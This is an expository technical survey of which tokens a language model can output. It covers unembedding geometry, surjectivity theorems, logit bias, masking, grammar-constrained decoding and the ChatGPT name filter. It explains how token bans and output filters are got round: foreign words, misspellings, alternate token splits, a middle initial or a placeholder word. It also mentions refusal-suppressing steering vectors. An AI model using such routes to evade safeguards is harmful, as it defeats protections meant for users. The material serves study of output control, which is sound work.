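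The experiment shows that a model can fail to rank a token first even when a winning region is available, because training doesn't find that region. It is less clear why training fails. Each run had the same total length, so a larger vocabulary left fewer examples of each token. Godey and Artzi point out that even in the largest vocabulary, each token should occur about 300 times. But each text repeats its token 64 times, so those occurrences come from only about five texts, compared with 625 in the smallest vocabulary. In the largest vocabulary, a typical token was the target in about five of the 5,000 steps, and training pushed its row away in all the others. Giving each token the same number of texts at every vocabulary size would show how much of the failure is due to rarity.

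### Gradient loss at the output layer

Godey and Artzi also directly measured how much of the feedback is lost. The gradient of the loss with respect to the logits has one number per token, but the gradient that reaches the hidden state has only d numbers. The part of the logit gradient at a right angle to all d columns of the unembedding matrix never reaches the hidden state. In GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3 models, this part had 95–99% of the full gradient's length.

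The lost part has 95–99% of the full length, and the surviving part has 14–31%. These add up to more than 100% because the two parts are at right angles, so their squared lengths add up rather than their lengths. The surviving share is close to what narrowness alone would predict, since a random d-dimensional subspace of a V-dimensional space keeps about √(d/V) of a vector's length, which is 12% for GPT-2 small.

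How much the network loses is debatable. As long as the unembedding matrix stays fixed, no change to the hidden state could move the logits in the lost directions, so the layers below still receive the correct derivative of the loss. But Godey and Artzi found that changing the logits directly along their own gradient reduced the loss far more than an equally large change made through the hidden states.

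The researchers also trained eight models with about 2 billion parameters and identical layers below the output, but limited their output layers to different widths, from 32 to 4,096 dimensions. The widest model reached the narrowest model's final loss with about one-sixteenth of the training text. This comparison does not isolate the gradient's effect either, because a narrower output layer also restricts the distributions a model can represent. The researchers tried three ways to repair the gradient without redesigning the layer, but all three slowed training.

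Whether the compression itself does harm is a causal question, and Murugan (2026) treats it as one in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, a reply developed with OpenAI's coding agent Codex.

### How a silent token can return

Land and Bartolo could not raise the output probability of Jamba's start-of-text marker above about one in 100 million, even though the marker clearly occurred in training. Because the marker always comes first, it is part of the input but never a target, so gradients only push its probability down. At one in 100 million, sampling without a cutoff would still produce it about once in every 100 million tokens, but top-k or top-p sampling would normally remove it.

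A little further training can make such a token rank first. One step of plain gradient descent with the token as the target raises its logit at hidden state h by η(1 − pᵢ)|h|². If |h|² is 5,120 and η is 0.001, the logit rises by about 5.1, and the token's odds against any token with an unchanged logit rise more than 150-fold. Developers rely on this when they reserve unused tokens in a vocabulary for later fine-tuning.

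Unusual prompts can make a model output such tokens without any extra training. When Land and Bartolo asked Mistral's large commercial model to repeat under-trained strings, it occasionally replied with control tokens they had not been trying to produce, including a marker for tool calls and one generically named "control" plus a number.

Testing can put an upper bound on how often a token appears. If a token is absent from a million independent replies to randomly chosen prompts, we can be 95% confident that it appears in fewer than about three replies per million for prompts of that kind. This bound doesn't apply to prompts designed to produce the token.

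## Which hidden states an input can produce

The hull test covers every prompt, but only because it lets the hidden state be any vector at all. A real model produces only some of those vectors, and which ones depends on what we accept as an input:

| Input | Who can supply it | How many there are |
|---|---|---|
| Any input embedding: freely chosen vectors fed to the first layer in place of token embeddings | Someone who runs the model's code | A continuum |
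| Any text prompt: any sequence of tokens up to the model's length limit | Any user, for sequences the tokeniser can produce | Finitely many, but astronomically many |
| Prompts people write | Ordinary users | A tiny share of all text prompts |

Each set contains the next. If no input embedding can put a token first, no prompt can, and if an everyday prompt puts a token first, the wider sets also contain a hidden state that does. But a wider set may contain such a state even when a narrower one does not.

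### Any input embedding

Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, asked whether a trained network can output any vector we name, given the right input. Mathematicians call a function with this property surjective. The main theorem concerns the standard building block of a Transformer, which normalises its input x, applies a function f (attention or a small feed-forward network), and adds the result to the original input:

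g(x) = x + f(LN(x))

Adding x back is called a residual connection, and normalising before f rather than after the addition is called pre-layer normalisation. The theorem is that g is surjective whenever f is continuous.

Normalisation limits the size of the update f(LN(x)), while x itself can be as large as we like. In one dimension, suppose the update always lies between −3 and 3 and we want the output x + f(LN(x)) to be 10. At x = 7 the output is at most 10, and at x = 13 it is at least 10. Since the output changes continuously, it equals 10 for some x from 7 to 13.

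With more dimensions, the proof needs Brouwer's fixed-point theorem: a continuous function that maps a solid ball into itself leaves at least one point where it was. The steps are:

1. LN(x) always lies in a ball of fixed size, and f is continuous, so the length of f(LN(x)) never exceeds some number M.
2. Choose a target y and define F(x) = y − f(LN(x)). The length of F(x) never exceeds |y| + M.
3. F therefore maps the ball of radius |y| + M + 1 around the origin into itself. By Brouwer's theorem, some point x* satisfies F(x*) = x*.
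4. This means x* = y − f(LN(x*)), so x* + f(LN(x*)) = y. The input x* produces the target.

The proof requires only that normalisation be continuous and bounded, so it also works for RMSNorm. The tiny constant under the root keeps the division continuous at zero. The proof also extends to sequences of vectors. A whole stack of blocks is surjective, whatever its weights, because we can start from the target and work back one block at a time.

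The residual connection is essential for guaranteeing that every output can be produced. Without one, a two-layer feed-forward network may compute each output coordinate as a weighted sum of numbers that are never negative. If the weights for one coordinate are all positive, that coordinate can't fall below a fixed value. Jiang and Haghtalab show that, with some weights, there are also many outputs that attention alone can't produce.

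The theorem as stated also assumes continuity, so it does not cover mixture-of-experts models, which include many of the largest current models. These models pass each token through only a few of many sub-networks, and the output can jump when the choice of sub-networks changes.

An attacker needs to control only the last input vector. In a model that reads from left to right, that vector has no effect on earlier positions, so the same argument works with those positions held fixed. Any text followed by one freely chosen vector can lead to any output of the last block.

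### From a vector to a token

To get from a vector to a token, Jiang and Haghtalab need a direction that separates the token's row from all the others. Surjectivity then guarantees that some input makes the last block output a very long vector in that direction, which ranks the token first and gives it a probability close to 1. By the hull theorem, every token outside the hull has such a direction. A never-first token has none, so surjectivity cannot make it rank first.

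This account leaves out the final normalisation, which comes after the last block and fixes the vector's length. In a model with RMSNorm, no output bias and no learned weight equal to zero, the hidden state can still point in any direction. Every token outside the hull can therefore rank first for some input embedding, so the hull test is exact for this set of inputs. But the token's probability may stay well below 1. In the earlier example, token M, moved 0.01 outside its triangle, reached only about 51% with a hidden state of length 72.

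With LayerNorm, input embeddings can produce every vector that the final normalisation allows, but those vectors form a shifted surface with fewer dimensions than the full space. A token can rank first only if at least one vector on that surface gives it the highest score.

Jiang and Haghtalab tested the theory on GPT-2 with 45 target texts. Twenty were sentences of 7 to 37 words from 2025 *New York Times* articles, which GPT-2 cannot have seen in training. The other 25 were strings of 2 to 50 random vocabulary items, 650 items in all. They found input embeddings that produced all 45 texts. Each input vector produced one word at its own position, so GPT-2 was not writing the texts in reply to a prompt.

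The random strings help test whether LayerNorm keeps some of GPT-2's tokens from ever ranking first. If the 650 items were independent draws from the vocabulary and the test used the complete output layer, success on all of them suggests that input embeddings can make more than 99.5% of the tokens rank first. Up to about 230 tokens could still be impossible to rank first this way.

The theorem assumes direct control of the input embeddings, which users of a deployed model rarely have. Jiang and Haghtalab say it does not directly apply to attacks using text. The theorem also shows only that an input exists. Finding it may take an impractical amount of computation, and the input may be very large or unlike anything in the training data.

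Generating several tokens is harder still. In a simplified model that feeds each output vector back as the next input, the blocks can move a vector at most a distance C, so no input can produce two consecutive outputs more than C apart.

An ordinary language model feeds back the chosen token's embedding instead, so by the same reasoning every output of the last block lies within C of some row of the embedding matrix. *The Geometry of LLM Logits (an analytical outer bound)* (Ganapavarapu, 2025) adds up similar limits for each block to find a bounded region that contains the logits for every prompt, but does not claim that prompts reach all of it. Such limits may exclude few tokens. The final normalisation discards the vector's length, so they exclude a direction only when the blocks' updates are too small to turn the embedding that way.

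### Text prompts produce isolated points

We can list all text prompts by length, first those of one token, then those of two, and so on. Each prompt produces one vector at its last position. This list of points takes up no volume, so almost every vector in d-dimensional space is one that no prompt produces exactly.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that these points are almost certainly all different. A function is injective if no two inputs give the same output. The theorem makes three main assumptions:

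- The starting weights are random draws from a continuous distribution.
- Training consists of finitely many steps of gradient descent, with step sizes between 0 and 1.
- The network's components are real-analytic, which means that near every point they equal their Taylor series. Common smooth activation functions such as GELU meet this condition.

With probability 1, any two different prompts within the length limit then produce different vectors at the last position.

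Nikolaou and colleagues prove this by letting D(θ) be the squared distance between the vectors of two different prompts when the network's weights are θ. A real-analytic function such as D is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. The researchers construct one setting of the weights for which the two vectors differ, so D is not zero everywhere. Random starting weights therefore give the two prompts different vectors with probability 1. The same holds for all pairs at once, because there are finitely many. A gradient step cannot map a positive volume of weights into a set with no volume, so the result still holds after training.

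Someone can still build a collision deliberately. If two tokens have identical embeddings, swapping one for the other in a prompt changes nothing.

The researchers also compared the vectors for 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.62 apart, and the threshold for a collision was one millionth. They then took the ten prompts whose vectors were closest together and extended each with every token in the vocabulary. They compared as many as 343 billion of the resulting pairs per model and again found no collisions.

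The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round. If Qwen3.8-27B stores each entry in 16 bits, a hidden state of 5,120 entries takes up 81,920 bits. Specifying one of 248,320 tokens takes about 17.9 bits, so specifying a prompt of 4,600 tokens takes more than 82,000. There are therefore more prompts of that length than possible hidden states, and some of those prompts must produce the same one.

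Such collisions are hard to find in practice. Nikolaou and colleagues found none after rounding models' weights to 8 or 4 bits. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports none when the internal vectors were rounded to 8 bits, but a modest number at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers.

### Steered states and prompts

Some researchers control a model by activation steering, which adds a chosen vector to the model's internal vectors while it runs. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove that, almost surely, no text prompt can produce the same internal vectors without steering.

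Adding a random steering vector at one layer produces, with probability 1, a hidden state that no prompt can produce. For a prompt to match the steered state, the steering vector would have to equal the exact difference between the vectors of two texts. There are only countably many such differences, since all possible texts can be put in a list, and a vector drawn from a continuous distribution has probability 0 of equaling any of them.

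Researchers usually make a steering vector by running the model on two contrasting sets of prompts and subtracting one set's average vector from the other's, so the result depends on the model's weights and is not random. For this case, Mishra and colleagues adapt the argument about real-analytic functions. They assume that each set has at least two prompts, that the prompts differ in length, and that no position has the same token throughout a set. They also prove that a steering vector chosen to force a match at one position almost surely fails to produce a match at the next.

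The tests used three small chat models, with about 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, and two steering vectors, one that suppressed refusals and one that produced a malicious persona. For each steering vector, the researchers tested ten prompts with an algorithm from Nikolaou and colleagues that recovers a prompt from the internal vectors the model computes for it. The algorithm recovered every prompt from the unsteered vectors. With steered vectors, it found no match even for the first token, though the nearest candidates usually reproduced the original prompt.

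That search considered only prompts of the original length. To test longer prompts, the researchers put up to 64 example exchanges before a request. With 32 or 64 examples, one model's answers began to resemble its steered answers, but its internal vectors were further from the steered vectors than they were with no examples.

Mishra and colleagues also state that steered behaviour "is not exhibited by any real prompt". This claim is stronger than their theorem, which concerns only exact vectors. The test with example exchanges also counts against the claim, because similar behaviour appeared with quite different vectors. The proof does not cover rounding, although a test on a model rounded to 4 bits gave the same result. The researchers leave open how close prompts can come to a steered state.

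### Missing a state without missing a token

The theorems of Jiang and Haghtalab and of Mishra and colleagues are compatible because they allow different inputs. In a model that meets the conditions of both theorems, some input embedding produces a given steered vector exactly, but almost surely no text does.

Neither theorem determines which tokens a text prompt can put first. A prompt can put a token first by producing any hidden state in that token's winning region. Without a bias, the winning region of any token outside the hull is a cone with positive volume, so any state close enough to a winning state also puts the token first.

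*How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) shows a flat slice through these regions for the small model Qwen-2 0.5B, passing through the final vectors of three prompts. The vector for "The quick brown fox" falls in the region for "jumps", the one for "https://" in the region for "www", and the one for "In a distant future" in the region for a comma. The regions with the largest areas appear as coloured patches around and between the three points.

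However, a region can have volume and still contain no hidden state that a prompt can produce. If a toy model with the earlier tokens A = (4, 0), B = (−2, 3) and C = (−2, −3) could produce only 360 hidden states, one for each whole degree around a circle, those states would miss almost every point on the circle. But A's winning region is about 127 degrees wide, so more than 100 of them would still rank A first.

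When we add M, the token just outside the edge between A and B, it ranks first only at angles from about 63.26 to 63.61 degrees. No whole number of degrees falls in that range, so no prompt puts M first, although M passes the hull test and a suitable input embedding would put it first. If prompts could produce every tenth of a degree, four of those angles would put M first.

In a real model, we can't establish whether a prompt can put a given token first just by counting the possible prompts. As with the random directions tried on GPT-J, random hidden states would almost never land in a given winning region, even a wide one. If prompts to a model with 5,120 dimensions and 248,320 tokens produced random directions, they would have to be more than 140 tokens long before we could expect one to fall within 45 degrees of a chosen direction. Much shorter prompts put tokens first in practice because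 the network has learned to produce hidden states in those tokens' winning regions, but we have to measure whether it can do this for a particular token.

Counting is more informative about long texts. If a model cannot distinguish input vectors closer together than ε, and r limits the size of their entries, Meyer and colleagues show that m input vectors can produce at most

(1 + 2r/ε)^(dm)

different texts under greedy decoding. The number of conceivable texts grows exponentially with their length, so beyond a length proportional to m, some texts are impossible even with freely chosen input vectors. Sampling cannot give such a text a probability above 50% either. If it could, every token in the text would have a probability above one half at its step, and greedy decoding would have produced the text.

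This bound does not exclude any single token. A vocabulary of V tokens has only V one-token texts, and in a real model the bound for a single input vector is far larger than V.

### How often short prompts put a chosen token first

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, made an early attempt to measure this. They took excerpts of Wikipedia text, chose a target token for each, and used automated search to look for up to ten tokens that, placed before the excerpt, would make greedy decoding emit the target immediately after it. The excerpts in the largest test had 8 to 32 tokens. The results for the open model Falcon-7b were:

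| How the researchers chose the target | Share of targets reached |
|---|---|
| The token that really came next, in 5,000 excerpts | 97.16% |
| The 75 tokens the model considered most likely, for each of 25 excerpts | At least 89.39% |
| Tokens drawn evenly from the most to the least likely | 46.43% |

Llama-7b and Falcon-40b also exceeded 97% on the first test and 85% on the second. Those two tests were easier because they used targets that the model or the text already favoured. The third comes closer to measuring whether a prompt can put an arbitrary token first.

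Among the targets that the search reached in the third test, those that started near the bottom of the ranking needed about as many added tokens as those that started near the top. The search ranked some of the least likely tokens first by adding four tokens or fewer. A very low probability in one context is therefore poor evidence that a token can't be ranked first in another.

The 54% of targets that the search missed may still be reachable. There are far more ten-token prompts than any computer could try, so the search covered only some of them. The excerpt also had to stay directly before the target. A user who can write the whole prompt doesn't have that constraint and can ask the model to repeat a word.

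Land and Bartolo's repetition test used that freedom, and nearly all of OLMo's eligible tokens passed it. This is the best evidence here about prompts that people might write, but a token needed a probability of only 1% to pass, and it could rank far below first at that probability.

Bhargava and colleagues also prove a limit on how much added tokens can control the output of a single self-attention layer. The output combines a part due to the fixed text with a part due to the k added tokens. To produce a particular output vector, the added tokens have to cancel any component of the fixed text's part that is at a right angle to that vector. They can't do so when the component's length exceeds kγ, where γ depends on the layer's weights, the fixed text and the largest allowed size of an added vector.

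The search results and the theorem concern different quantities, although a review, *When control meets large language models* (2026), presents the first as a lower bound on what prompts can reach and the second as an upper bound for self-attention. The search counts tokens that a whole model ranks first, while the theorem excludes exact output vectors of one layer. A layer that cannot produce an exact vector may still produce a nearby one, so the theorem does not exclude any token.

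More recent work studies broader measurable properties of a reply, such as length or formality. In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) treat a conversation as a control system and estimate which values of such a property a user's prompts can produce. They accept any value within a chosen margin of the target, because text prompts can produce only a countable set of values. They found that control was "surprisingly fragile" and depended heavily on the model and the task.

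Their method samples prompts at random and comes with a guarantee. To be confident, with probability 1 − δ, of seeing every one of N possible outcomes that occurs with probability at least p, it is enough to take

max(N, ln(δ/N) / ln(1 − p))

samples, rounded up. With ten possible outcomes, 104 samples give 95% confidence of seeing every outcome that occurs at least 5% of the time. Cheng and colleagues describe outcomes missing from the sample as unreachable with that confidence, but the guarantee covers only outcomes at least as common as p. If one prompt in 10,000 produces an outcome, there is about a 99% chance that 104 samples will miss it.

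## From excluding a token to excluding a text

Suppose a developer proves that a certain token can never rank first, and wants to conclude that a harmful text containing it can never appear. The conclusion needs five premises:

1. The token can never rank first.
2. The software always emits the top-ranked token.
3. Every way of writing the text uses that token.
4. No other text conveys the same content.
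5. The reader gets exactly what the model writes.

The hull test can prove only the first. The second depends on the decoding software, the third on the tokeniser, the fourth on language, and the fifth on what happens to the text after the model writes it.

### Sampling gives a token many chances

Under plain sampling, a never-first token keeps some probability at every step. If that probability averages one in a million, the token should appear about 1,000 times in a billion steps, which is a million replies averaging 1,000 tokens. The chance that it never appears in those replies is e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or less than one in 10⁴³⁴. For the chance of even one appearance to be below 1%, the average probability would have to be under one in 100 billion.

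Sampling rules that drop unlikely tokens help only if they drop this token every time. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) describes greedy decoding as the extreme case, since it drops every token but one. Even top-k sampling with k = 2 can still keep such a token, as the example of "perhaps" showed.

Dropping every token below a fixed probability can guarantee that a never-first token won't appear in the output, because that token's probability has a cap. If the model has no output bias and the token's row is the plain average of 10,000 other rows, its probability can't exceed 1 in 10,001, so a cutoff of 0.1% always excludes it.

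The same paper proposes a sampling rule that uses the unembedding matrix. It averages all the matrix's rows, weighted by the model's probabilities, and checks whether another distribution could produce the same average with token i at zero probability. If no such distribution exists, and training has minimised the loss, token i must have a true probability above zero, so it is safe to sample.

A never-first token can't pass this test. In the four-token example, we can always take D's probability and give half of it to A and a quarter each to B and C, which leaves the average unchanged. A sampler that emitted only passing tokens would therefore never emit D, even though it draws at random. But the published method combines the test with a probability threshold, so it can still keep a never-first token whose probability is high.

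### The same text from other tokens

A string of n characters can be split into tokens in up to 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways, because we can either cut or not cut at each of the n − 1 gaps between characters. "Cat" has four possible splits: cat, c|at, ca|t and c|a|t. "David Mayer", with 11 characters, has up to 1,024. The real number is usually smaller because every piece has to be in the vocabulary.

*Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) represents the splits as paths through a diagram. Each position in the string is a point, and each token that fits between two positions is an arrow. To exclude the string, we would have to remove enough arrows to break every path.

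The most common tokenisers build their vocabularies up from single bytes, so every English letter is also a token, and a model can spell "cat" one letter at a time. To block the word, we must exclude at least one of "c", "a" and "t", along with any longer tokens that could replace the missing letter. Excluding "t", "at" and "cat" removes every split of "cat", but it has the serious drawback of making many unrelated words harder to write. The model could also still write "cats" as "ca" followed by "ts".

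Models can understand text that is split into tokens in unusual ways. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared three chat models' scores on 20 benchmarks when prompts were split at random places with their scores on standard prompts. Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct kept 93.4% of its performance on average with random splits, and 90.8% when every character was a separate token. OLMo-2-7B-Instruct kept 73.1% and 62.0%, respectively.

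The models nevertheless wrote their answers in standard splits, so the number of possible splits is a poor guide to ordinary output. But excluding a standard token makes other splits of the same text more likely. If the standard token has a probability of 99% and the first piece of another split has 0.6%, masking the standard token raises the other piece's probability to 60%.

A user of OpenAI's developer forum tried something similar with GPT-4o, in reply to a 2024 post by xiao.lu about logit_bias, a setting that adds a number from −100 to 100 to a chosen token's logit. The user asked for "Hello World" with a bias of −100 on both of its tokens, and the model wrote "hello, world!". After four more bans, it wrote "Hello World" with extra spaces and punctuation.

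The user thought this last reply contained no banned tokens, but the published token numbers include the one for " World", which was banned. Those numbers probably come from retokenising the finished text. If the ban held, the model must have written the word using a non-standard split into tokens.

### The same meaning in other words

xiao.lu had wanted to keep the word "online" out of summaries. With a bias of −100 on its tokens, GPT-4o mini wrote "онлайн", the Russian word for "online", in the middle of an English sentence. Other runs produced Korean, and a ban on "free" led to its Chinese translation. Another user got Korean, Chinese and Spanish words for "experience". Both users saw this only with GPT-4o mini, and the second reported that other models rephrased the sentence instead.

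Either result defeats the fourth premise. OpenAI's help pages give a more ordinary example, in which a model discouraged from writing "pot" might write "saucepan". *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) cites a benchmark in which models got round bans by slightly changing a word's spelling or using a closely related form of it. Harmful instructions are just as usable with a misspelling or a foreign word in them.

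Control markers are an exception, because software responds to the token itself. A reply ends when the model emits the end marker, but not when it spells out the marker's name in ordinary letters. If the end marker could never rank first, greedy decoding would continue until it reached a length limit or another stopping rule. If software starts a tool only when it receives one dedicated token, excluding that token prevents the tool call. The third and fourth premises hold for such tokens, and a proof about one row of the unembedding matrix can also establish how the model will behave.

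### The name ChatGPT could not write

In late November 2024, users found that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer" and stopped with an error message such as "I'm unable to produce a response". Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) lists five other names with the same effect, including Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI over false claims by ChatGPT.

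Ars Technica attributed the failure to a hard-coded filter that acts on the model's output before it reaches the user. The names caused no trouble in OpenAI's API or its test site for developers, so the cause was not a token the model could never rank first.

Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor whose name was on the list, describes the filter in an essay in the Berkman Klein Center's *Possibilities & Perils in the Digital Space* (2025). ChatGPT wrote his name when his middle initial was included, and it answered normally when asked to replace the name with a word such as "banana". Otherwise, the reply sometimes stopped before the name and sometimes a couple of syllables into it, which suggests that the filter checked the text while ChatGPT was displaying it.

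OpenAI told Zittrain that the mechanism was a patch from early 2023 that blocked names because of privacy requests or persistent false statements. OpenAI said that one of its tools had wrongly flagged David Mayer's name, and the company had lifted the block by 3 December.

The fifth premise therefore fails in two ways. Software can remove text that the model writes, and a reader can restore text that the model doesn't write, for instance by replacing "banana" with the name.

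Unlike a ban on tokens, a filter that reads the finished text is unaffected by how the text is split into tokens. But ChatGPT's filter still missed a name written with a middle initial, and it had side effects. Ars Technica points out that a teacher with a student called David Mayer could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. The prompt engineer Riley Goodside showed that an image with the name in faint, barely legible type could interrupt someone else's session.

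### Whether geometry can guarantee an output

Without a bias, no token can rank first for every hidden state. Token i outranks token j at the hidden state h when (wᵢ − wⱼ) · h > 0. Replacing h with −h flips the sign of this expression for every pair of tokens, so the token that ranked first at h ranks last at −h.

RMSNorm allows the reversal because reversing its input also reverses its output, so h and −h lie on the same stretched sphere. In models that meet the conditions of Jiang and Haghtalab's theorem, freely chosen input embeddings can produce both directions, but text prompts might not. A token could therefore in principle rank first after every prompt, but we could never prove this from the unembedding matrix alone.

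With a bias, one token can always win if the hidden states have a limited length. If no hidden state is longer than R, token i ranks first every time when

bᵢ − bⱼ > R × |wᵢ − wⱼ| for every other token j.

The condition comes from the hidden state that is worst for token i against token j, which has length R and points in the direction from i's row to j's row. At that state, the rows make token i's score R × |wᵢ − wⱼ| lower than token j's, so i's bias must exceed j's by more than that for i to score higher. The condition is exact if every vector of length R can occur as a hidden state. If only some can, it is still sufficient but may be stricter than necessary.

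Suppose every hidden state in the four-token example has length √2. D's row is 3 away from A's and √18 away from B's and C's, so the condition requires D's bias to lead by more than √2 × √18 = 6. At the hidden state (−1, 1), B's logit is 5 and D's is −1 plus its bias, so a bias of 6 would only tie D with B. With a bias of 6.1, D ranks first at every hidden state of this length.

A large enough bias added by software has the same effect. In their work on closed models, Finlayson and colleagues assume that no two logits differ by more than the largest bias a customer may add, so tokens given that bias rank above the rest. Gemma 2's soft cap keeps every logit between −30 and 30, so adding more than 60 to one of them after the cap always puts that token first.

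Sampling a token reliably requires a wider margin than ranking it first. If a token's logit exceeds those of the 248,319 other tokens in Qwen3.8-27B's vocabulary by at least m, its probability is at least 1/(1 + 248,319 × e⁻ᵐ). To guarantee a probability of 99.9%, m must be about 19.3.

A token that ranks first at every step is useless for writing, because greedy decoding would repeat it endlessly. A developer who wants a fixed opening, such as a warning, can have the software force the required token at each step. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) treats this as a special case of restricted decoding, where only one token is permitted, so the model emits it with certainty.

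Without a bias, geometry can still guarantee, apart from ties, that the top-ranked token comes from a certain group. This happens when every token outside the group is a never-first token. In the four-token example, the top-ranked token is always A, B or C because D can never rank first.

### Editing a token's row

A developer who wants to exclude a token on purpose has several options:

| Method | Under greedy decoding | Under sampling |
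|---|---|---|
| Replace the token's row with an average of other rows | The token never ranks strictly first | It keeps some probability, up to a cap |
| Set the row to zero | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| Add a negative bias | The token never ranks first if the bias outweighs its largest possible lead | Its probability shrinks but stays above zero |
| Apply an output mask | The token never appears | The token never appears |
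| Restrict decoding to a grammar that forbids a string | The string never appears, in any split | The string never appears, in any split |

The first method applies the hull theorem directly. If the output layer has a bias, the theorem's condition on the bias must also hold. The best choice for the token's row is the plain average of all the other rows, which keeps the token's probability at or below one divided by the vocabulary size. For Qwen3.8-27B, the token could still appear up to about 4,000 times in a billion steps. An average of only two rows is riskier because it may lie on the edge of the hull, where a rounding error can push it outside.

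Replacing one token's row can also let another token rank first. Suppose we replace A's row in the four-token example with the average of the other three, which is (−1, 0). A can no longer rank first, but D now can. At the hidden state (1, 0), D's logit is 1, A's is −1, and B's and C's are −2. D had been inside the hull only because A was a corner. A developer who edits a row therefore has to test the other tokens again.

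If the model uses one table for both embedding and unembedding, the edit also impairs how it processes prompts that contain the token. Wherever the token occurs, the network now receives a blend of the embeddings of thousands of unrelated tokens. A developer can avoid this by storing the two tables separately, which takes more memory.

Setting the row to zero may fail, though it looks simpler. The token's logit is then always zero, so it ranks first whenever every other logit is negative. If the input and output embedding tables are shared, this method also has the same drawback when the model reads the token.

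### Biases and masks

A negative bias lowers a token's score without changing any rows. The token can never rank first if the bias is larger in magnitude than its greatest possible lead over one rival. The best rival to use is the one whose row is nearest the token's own. In the four-token example, with hidden states of length √2, A leads D by at most about 4.243, so a bias of −4.25 guarantees that A never ranks first. But at the hidden state (√2, 0), the biased score of A is less than 0.01 below D's, and sampling still picks A about 49% of the time.

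Larger negative biases make a token rare. At a temperature of 1, a bias of −8 divides the token's odds by about 2,981, which turns a probability of 90% into 0.3%. A bias of −100 divides the odds by about 10⁴³. An output mask replaces the logit with minus infinity, whose exponential is zero, so the token's probability is exactly zero under every decoding rule. Masking is the only one of these methods that excludes a token under sampling without assumptions about the hidden states. It requires only that the software apply the mask at every step and leave at least one other token to choose from.

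The effect on the text depends on how much probability the model gave the excluded token. Masking multiplies the remaining probabilities by 1/α, where α is their total before masking. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* calls the resulting distortion a "projection tax", which equals −ln α per step. The tax is only 0.01 if the excluded token had a probability of 1%, but it is 4.6 if the token had 99%, because the model must then use a continuation that was very unlikely before masking.

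Long lists of bans can badly damage a model's writing. Paech and colleagues put a bias of −100 on the first tokens of 2,000 to 8,000 overused words and phrases in Google's Gemma-3-12B. With 8,000, writing quality fell to 28 out of 100, and the text became repetitive, misspelled and incoherent. Much of the harm occurs because different words share tokens. If "catatonic" is split into "cat" and "atonic", banning "cat" also blocks every other word that starts with that token.

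Smaller tests gave similar results. Schmalbach reports in *I Tried to Make AI Writing Sound Human by Banning AI Words* that a bias of −100 on a list of words made DeepSeek V4 Flash drop all of them and then repeat the same text until it reached the length limit. With a bias of −8, the model's rewrites of eight articles still contained 180 of the 264 listed words in the originals. Six of the eight rewrites were acceptable, compared with seven without a bias.

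So many words probably survived because the model was copying, even though −8 divides a word's odds by about 2,981. If a word in the source article has a probability of 99.99% in the rewrite, its odds are 9,999 to 1, and dividing them by 2,981 still leaves a probability of about 77%.

Paech and colleagues propose acting on whole strings instead. Their sampler lets the model write until a forbidden string is complete, goes back to the string's first token, lowers that token's probability and draws again. In the test with Gemma-3-12B, it removed all the forbidden strings and writing quality rose slightly, but generation speed fell by 69–96%, depending on the number of forbidden strings.

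Even this sampler does not strictly exclude a string. At full strength, it multiplies the first token's probability by 10⁻¹⁰. If the model picks the same token again, the software allows the string to avoid an endless loop.

The researchers also trained the model to avoid the strings without relying on the sampler. This removed 83–92% of them and kept writing quality within 1% of the original model's. The training doesn't slow generation, but the model can still produce the strings.

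### Restricting the output to a grammar

A grammar is a set of rules that determines which complete strings are valid, such as the rules for well-formed computer code. At each step, the software works out which tokens could still lead to a valid string and masks the rest. The grammar's rules apply to characters, so they can exclude a string however it is split into tokens.

To forbid "cat", for example, the software only has to remember how much of the word the text so far ends with:

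- It always masks tokens that contain "cat".
- If the text ends in "c", it also masks tokens that start with "at".
- If the text ends in "ca", it also masks tokens that start with "t".

This makes the third premise unnecessary and works with both sampling and greedy decoding. It also blocks "catalogue" unless the rules include word boundaries, and it does not block "kitten".

The mask takes effect late, so a model writing "cat" in small pieces may produce "ca", which is permitted, before the mask blocks "t". It then has to continue with something else, perhaps a misspelling. *GrammarRL* (2026) describes the general problem that masking guarantees a valid form but makes each decision locally.

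*Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) shows the effect with a small example. A model writes three binary digits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the grammar requires exactly one 1. The three valid strings, 001, 010 and 100, are equally likely under the model, so each should have a probability of one third. With masking, the first digit is still 0 or 1 with equal probability. If it is 1, only 100 is possible, so that string gets a probability of one half. The other two get a quarter each.

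The distortion can be much larger. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives an example in which a five-digit binary string that starts with 0 must be all zeros, while one that starts with 1 can continue with any digits. The model assigns equal probability to the 17 valid strings, but masking gives 00000 a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/17.

We could avoid the distortion by letting the model write a complete reply without restrictions, discarding it if it is invalid, and trying again. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) uses the resulting distribution as the standard of correctness. To match it while masking, the software would need the probability, for each token, that the rest of the text will be valid. Calculating this exactly is impractical because it requires adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations.

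Starting again adds little computation when the forbidden string is rare. If it occurs in one reply in 1,000, replacing those replies adds only about 0.1%. But the user can't see any of the reply until the check is complete. Zittrain mentions speculation that ChatGPT checked replies while displaying them because most are harmless and checking every one first would slow the service.

Masking can also trap a model in a loop. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* gives the example of JSON, a common data format that allows any number of spaces between items. A model restricted to JSON may write spaces forever without breaking the format. Smaller models fall into such loops more often. One software library avoids them by allowing only a single space.

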